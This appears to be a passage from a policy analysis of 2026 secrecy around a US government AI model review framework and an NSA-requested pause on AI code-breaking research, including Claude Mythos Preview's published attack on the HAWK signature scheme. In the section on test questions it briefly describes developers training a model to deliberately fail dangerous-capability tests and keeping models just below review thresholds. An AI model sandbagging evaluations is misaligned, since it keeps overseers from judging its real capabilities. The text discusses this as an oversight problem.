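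A judge can settle some of this by reading the records privately, which the Supreme Court declined to do in *Reynolds*. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's reasons when it published its account on November 6. The lawsuit has already taken far longer than the 30-day reviews it concerns. The October refusal came 84 days after Protect Democracy's request, and most requesters can expect to wait at least as long. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests across the government reached a record in fiscal year 2025.

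### Who could still check

Companies and the government left different people able to check what they withheld:

| Withheld in 2026 | Who could check | What they could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, with access to the model | Little about flaws until someone had fixed them |
| METR's evidence on Anthropic | METR | Its conclusion, but not most of the best evidence |
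| CAISI's unpublished results | Other agencies | Nothing without the administration's consent |
| The testing framework | The companies at the briefings, and a judge if the lawsuit continues | Companies spoke only through anonymous leaks, but a judge could order its release |

In the short run, the companies were more open than the government. Within weeks, METR could publish a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, while CAISI's staff needed permission from officials who might not like their findings. But METR had access because Anthropic chose to give it. Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to seek records from a federal agency, though the process is slow, but nobody could have used it to get the same data from Anthropic.

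The companies at the briefings understood the subject and had seen the rules, but they were poor substitutes for independent reviewers because the government would be testing them. They had little reason to complain publicly about rules that were too weak. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depended on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". That desire would also discourage them from complaining about unfair rules.

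### Does secrecy favor the largest companies?

In a September letter, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the free-market R Street Institute (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest AI companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

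There is good evidence that the largest companies had better information about the framework than their competitors. Three of them edited the draft, and officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the later briefing. Suppose two companies are each building a model that the framework might cover. The one that has read the framework can schedule the 30-day review to run while it finishes its marketing, and lose no time. The other may not hear about the review until its model is ready. If it expects to earn $20 million in the first month, it must either wait and lose that much or release without the government's approval. Some companies might avoid the review altogether because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

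The choice of trusted partners could also strengthen large companies. If officials pick the partners from AI companies' customer lists, the leading companies' existing customers are likely to get the newest models first. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved".

The rules may burden the leading developers most. A company with a covered model may have to wait up to 30 days to release it and limit its own employees' use of it, while a competitor with a weaker or open-weight model can release at any time. That gives competitors a chance to catch up. Many smaller developers are also years or billions of dollars away from building a model that the framework would cover.

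Secrecy probably favors large companies, even if the framework as a whole does not. Nobody has yet identified a small company that lost a sale or delayed a model because of it, but the framework is only four months old. The government could easily remove the advantage by publishing the rules, without giving up any control over models. Smaller companies could then judge whether the rules were fair.

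In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written on behalf of Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) more broadly accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies. Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, and the released records do not show that officials have favored anyone under the framework. But secret criteria would make favoritism hard to detect, and they prevent honest officials from proving that they have treated companies equally.

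### Test questions, thresholds, rules and results

In AI testing, the case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, because developers may train later models, deliberately or not, on any that become public. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 40 percent of them without having seen them before. If it has memorized the answers to 50, it gets those right and solves 40 percent of the other 150, which is 60 more. Its score rises to 110, or 55 percent, although it has not become more capable. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer might instead want a low score and train a model to fail questions it could answer.

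CAISI, a federal unit, has shown that test questions can be kept secret while the results are published. When it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April, it chose its tests in advance so that it could not select them for their results. Some used questions that were not public. DeepSeek's own report had made the model look competitive with leading American models, but CAISI found that it did worse than they did on several tests the company had not reported, including a private test of software engineering. CAISI published the comparison and described its methods. Publishing a whole test can also be useful if many people need to run it. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Scale AI developed it through a partnership with CAISI, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)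 calls CAISSI.

Thresholds are a harder case. A developer that knows the exact score that triggers a government review could try to keep its model just below it. If the threshold is secret, however, developers can't plan for it and the public can't tell whether it is too high. The June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, so companies may learn more than the people they might endanger. Officials could describe the threshold in words, such as "a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help," and keep the test questions and exact score secret. Developers would then know roughly which models would be reviewed but would find it harder to game the test.

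Some test results can be temporarily dangerous to publish. If a test shows that a model is very good at attacking power stations, publishing the result before the model's release could encourage someone to steal it. After release, attackers can try the model themselves, and the result mostly helps defenders and customers. A short delay makes sense for some results, with a fixed date for publishing at least a summary. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith" when they could have evidence that others can verify.

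The government has kept its review rules as secret as its test questions, but the case for secrecy is weakest for the rules. Nobody can train a model to cheat on the tests by knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can appeal.

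## The 2026 pause on AI code-breaking research

In July 2026 Anthropic published a weakness that one of its AI models had found in a proposed method of securing the internet. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in methods already in use and told the public almost nothing about them. Both companies and Google had reportedly stopped looking for more, at the NSA's request.

### A weakness that Anthropic published

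The July finding concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A digital signature lets a browser check that it has reached a real bank and not an imitation. The bank signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody has yet built a large quantum computer, but one could do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer and would be able to break most signature schemes now in use. Researchers are therefore designing "post-quantum" replacements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the bureau that adopted DES, runs public contests to choose among them. In May, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed HAWK as one of nine signature schemes still under consideration.

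Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The researcher who oversaw the work was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave the model advice on managing the project.

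The Hacker News (2026) gives the old and new estimates of how many steps an attacker would need to recover a key:

| Version of HAWK | Old estimate | New estimate | Can anyone break it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes, in under four hours on one large server |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |

HAWK-256 became about 67 million times easier to break, but its designers had offered it only as a practice target. The versions meant for real use lost much of their safety margin but were still impractical to break. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need around ten million years to break HAWK-512.

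Anthropic told the designers about the result in June and published it on July 28. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a security vendor's account of the contest's public mailing list. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the scheme's strength but made it too inefficient to compete. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, said that HAWK was not completely broken and that the wider mathematics behind it had not failed, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

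Coordinated disclosure is rarely as easy as it was with HAWK. NIST learned of the weakness before anyone had installed the scheme, so attackers gained nothing from the publication.

Other people were close to the same result. A researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had drafted a weaker attack on HAWK, by a different route, on July 17. Leiden University reports that a human reached results similar to the AI's later in the same week, though news of the attack may have helped. The cryptographer Daan van Gent thought his earlier work with a colleague had been only one modest step short of the result. If Anthropic had kept its result secret, someone else would probably have found it within weeks. But independent rediscovery may have been unusually easy for HAWK, because the groundwork was public and the contest invited attacks.

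Anthropic also found that checking its model's work could take longer than the work itself. Mythos spent a week improving an attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. The full version of AES is unaffected. If such a result is kept secret, outside experts can't help check it, and the job falls to a small staff who may not be cryptographers.

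### What the companies told the government

In its July post, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It thought universities, industry and government would all need to contribute to the answer. Industry and government were already discussing the subject in private.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, a December 6 Axios article, VandeHei (2026) reported that these conversations had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause.

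Much of what the public knows about the pauses comes from two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. Geo News carried the Reuters report in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The companies report their progress privately | Axios, which names no source |
| October | Anthropic pauses | One anonymous source |
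| November | Google pauses | Two anonymous sources |
| By November 30 | OpenAI pauses | Press reports and two anonymous sources |
| December 2 | US agencies warn the public | The agencies |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say they found weaknesses | The companies |

Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all of them had. The agency did not respond to Reuters. In *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on December 8 that the NSA did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause.

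Some outsiders had guessed that something was happening. On October 22, Birch (2026) remarked in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was conspicuously missing from a list of 376 mathematical papers OpenAI had released that autumn. He asked why a company whose AI could break important codes would tell anyone. A Soviet physicist had once taken a similar hint from American silence about fission.

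On December 2 the NSA, the federal cyberdefense agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the call that night. The next day, British officials confirmed that the discovery existed.

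In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. According to the companies, the weaknesses came from the underlying mathematics rather than programming mistakes, so they had always been there. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

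The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, was more specific. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common kind of public-key cryptography. He may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the finding. But the official advice also pointed to these systems, because they are the main ones that the post-quantum standards replace. It is hard to tell defenders which systems to replace without also telling attackers which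 ones to examine.

### The NSA's proposed rules

Reuters' sources said that the NSA had shown AI companies a set of possible rules that went well beyond a temporary pause:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research.
- Commercial users of AI would have less ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

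All of this comes from the two anonymous sources. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended the proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Ordinary classification does not normally cover a company's own research, and cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. The government could try export controls, as it did with two Anthropic models in June, or rely on persuasion, as it seems to have done with the pause. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply with a rule even if no court would enforce it.

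A clearance requirement would restrict who could do the research, unlike the NSA's voluntary review of papers in the 1980s. Reuters said the requirement could be the strictest American control on cryptography since the export limits of the 1990s.

There is a good argument for the proposed first look, since the NSA employs people who can judge how serious a weakness is and who know which government systems depend on the affected code. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it might prefer to use a weakness for a while before anyone fixes it. Coordinated disclosure usually limits this temptation by setting a date for telling the public. Neither Reuters nor Axios reported that the NSA's proposals included a deadline or an outside body that could overrule the agency.

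Limits on commercial users would be the easiest of the rules to introduce, since Anthropic and OpenAI are already adding such safeguards. But a bank testing its own encryption may ask a model the same questions as a thief. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for a Washington think tank, argues that such restrictions could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Letting verified companies test their own systems would reduce the problem, though it would require someone to verify them.

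The NSA's influence may already extend beyond cryptography. VandeHei wrote that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He said the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which amounts to something like a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources, or give reasons for the decisions. The government's testing framework is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials made these decisions under it or whether a company could appeal.

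VandeHei considered the government's approach smart and thought the NSA was the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. That is a reason to give the NSA the work, but it doesn't justify keeping the work's existence secret.

### Stealing results and testing codes

Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' results and use them to advance its own efforts to break encryption. A pause reduces this danger because China cannot steal results that the companies have not produced. Officials may also doubt that the companies, which guard their own research, can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

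But the companies are still training better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, points out that China could steal a model instead and then use it to break encryption. He estimates that stopping only the cryptography research gains between a few months and a year or two. It also keeps defenders from learning in advance what attackers will be able to break. He would still accept the pause if the consequences of continuing were bad enough.

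Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that encryption was a "huge national security issue" and that officials were right to decide how the research happens and who sees the results. A company has poor information for making such decisions alone, because it does not know what foreign codebreakers have already found or how much old military equipment depends on a particular code. Altman's view carries some weight because he was accepting limits on his own company's research, although OpenAI has reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

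He also raised a practical problem. People who design a new algorithm have to look for ways to attack it, and those attacks may also work on older algorithms. Officials therefore cannot simply ban research on attacks and allow research on defenses.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers can disclose findings carefully without slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. She supports keeping a dangerous finding private while defenders prepare, but she wants researchers to keep looking. Her reasons are that a code earns trust by surviving attacks and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar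 discoveries. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument, although both companies had reportedly paused such research.

The HAWK case supports her on both points. Testing removed a weak candidate before anyone relied on it, and other researchers were already approaching the same result. But publishing the HAWK attack endangered nobody, while an attack on a code that protects bank transfers could do enormous damage if it leaked. The HAWK case is therefore little evidence of whether a company can find such an attack and keep it from leaking.

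How much defenders gain from more research also depends on which codes it tests. Finding another weakness in an old system would make the move to the new standards more urgent, but would not change the advice to move. Finding a weakness in a new standard would matter much more, because organizations are about to spend years installing the new standards.

On November 30, during its reported pause, Anthropic published research of this second sort on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company found no practical way to break either standard but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. If the NSA's rules stopped or hid work like this, the country could complete an expensive migration before learning that the standards it had chosen were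 weak.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would freely do what Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz replies that governments have restricted such mathematics for decades and that the restrictions largely work. History partly supports both views. Public-key cryptography stayed secret for at most four years, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16. The HAWK episode suggests that AI is shortening such periods, at least where several laboratories have similar models and are interested in the same problem.

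Foreign researchers could lose the most from a clearance requirement. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or restrict important research to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might even classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it.

That would also deprive the companies of people they need. Much of the expertise behind HAWK was in the Netherlands, where Ducas and van Gent work. If the government had classified Anthropic's attack, the company could not have sent it freely in June to the designers, who were among the people best able to judge whether it was right. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts also believe research controls would hurt national security.

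### Two months and 90 days

One of Reuters' sources compared the nearly two months Anthropic had lost to the pause with some estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The difference suggests that Chinese models could be about a month away from the level at which Anthropic stopped.

Other estimates of the Chinese lag are longer. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects Chinese models to make the same discoveries six to nine months later, and thinks himself that 12 months is more likely. Counting from October 2026 gives these dates:

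| Estimated lag | When Chinese models would reach the October level | Time left in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | January 2027 | About 1 month |
| 6 to 9 months | April to July 2027 | 4 to 7 months |
| 12 months | October 2027 | About 10 months |

On any of these dates, many organizations would still be using the old codes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but Google had previously aimed for 2029, and the federal deadline is 2030.

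The 90 days used in the subtraction measure how far behind Chinese models are in general, not in cryptography. A Chinese company with an equally good model would still have to search for weaknesses, check the results and pay for the computing power to use them. But China's government codebreakers may know more than its AI companies do.

A two-month pause also sets American companies back by less than two months, because their models keep improving in the meantime and a better one might do the missed work in days once the pause ends. The main loss is that defenders go without whatever the companies would have found. The size of that loss depends on when the pause ends, and nobody has announced a date.

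The two numbers also don't account for theft, a large part of the reason for pausing. As a hypothetical example, suppose an American company could find a weakness today that a Chinese laboratory would find independently in six months. If the company does the research and keeps the result secure, defenders get six months' warning. If China steals the result immediately, attackers get it six months sooner.

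| Chance of theft | Average warning gained | Average extra exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |

If a month of warning does as much good as a month of exposure does harm, continuing the research looks better when the chance of theft is below 50%. That assumption may be roughly true for a company that can replace its encryption quickly. But a hospital or power company that needs three years to do so gains little from six months' warning, so even a small risk of theft could justify the pause for these organizations.

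Some of the damage does not depend on who finds the weakness first. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Replacing a code in 2027 does not protect a message a spy copied in 2026. Delaying the attackers only makes the message older when they read it, which helps much more with a troop movement than with a medical record.

### A warning without details

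The December 2 warning could do some good without details because an organization can replace its old public-key codes without knowing what is wrong with them. The warning also came 30 days before a rule requiring new national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their own plans afterward.

The NSA's warning probably got more attention because such warnings are rare. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reported that Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, was surprised to see such a warning from the agency and called it "quite rare". People might pay less attention if the NSA issued an unexplained warning every month.

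But readers had to guess what the warning was about, and the timing misled them because Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier. Otto linked the NSA's advice to those papers, while Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, took it as a warning about quantum computers. Most computer managers were unlikely to understand it better than Eli Ben-Sasson, an experienced cryptographer.

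Linking the warning to the lattice papers could have been harmful, because it reversed the warning's advice. Suppose a hospital's computer manager reads on Monday that AI has weakened the mathematics behind the new standards. On Wednesday she reads that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography and that she should adopt the new standards quickly. If she thinks both stories are about the same discovery, waiting will seem sensible, even though the withheld findings concern the old codes she still uses.

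Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5 that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new standards. Those facts are very useful to defenders, and attackers learn almost nothing from them beyond what the advice to migrate already implied. Officials and companies that withhold the details of a weakness should put facts like these at the top of the first announcement.

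A warning without evidence also depends on trust, and the NSA has damaged the public's trust in it. Castro recalls that the 2013 Snowden disclosures showed the agency had secretly worked to weaken cryptographic protections, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST later withdrew that standard. Someone who remembers this might wonder whether the agency has another reason for wanting everyone to change codes. Support from Britain and eight companies makes that suspicion less plausible, but the public cannot check what those supporters learned in private.

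The uncertainty also affected investors, and bitcoin's price fell sharply after the announcement, according to Reuters. Bitcoin owners authorize payments with digital signatures, so a thief who could forge the signatures could take the money. If investors thought there was a 10 percent chance that the secret weakness would make bitcoin worthless, the price should fall by about 10 percent, even if the weakness turned out not to affect bitcoin. People with inside knowledge would know whether the fall was justified and could profit from it.

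The official wording also gave people reasons both to panic and to do nothing. The agencies denied an immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the threat significant and told its audience to act immediately. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should still move quickly to new algorithms. These positions are consistent because replacing encryption takes years, and an organization that waits for a working attack would start too late.
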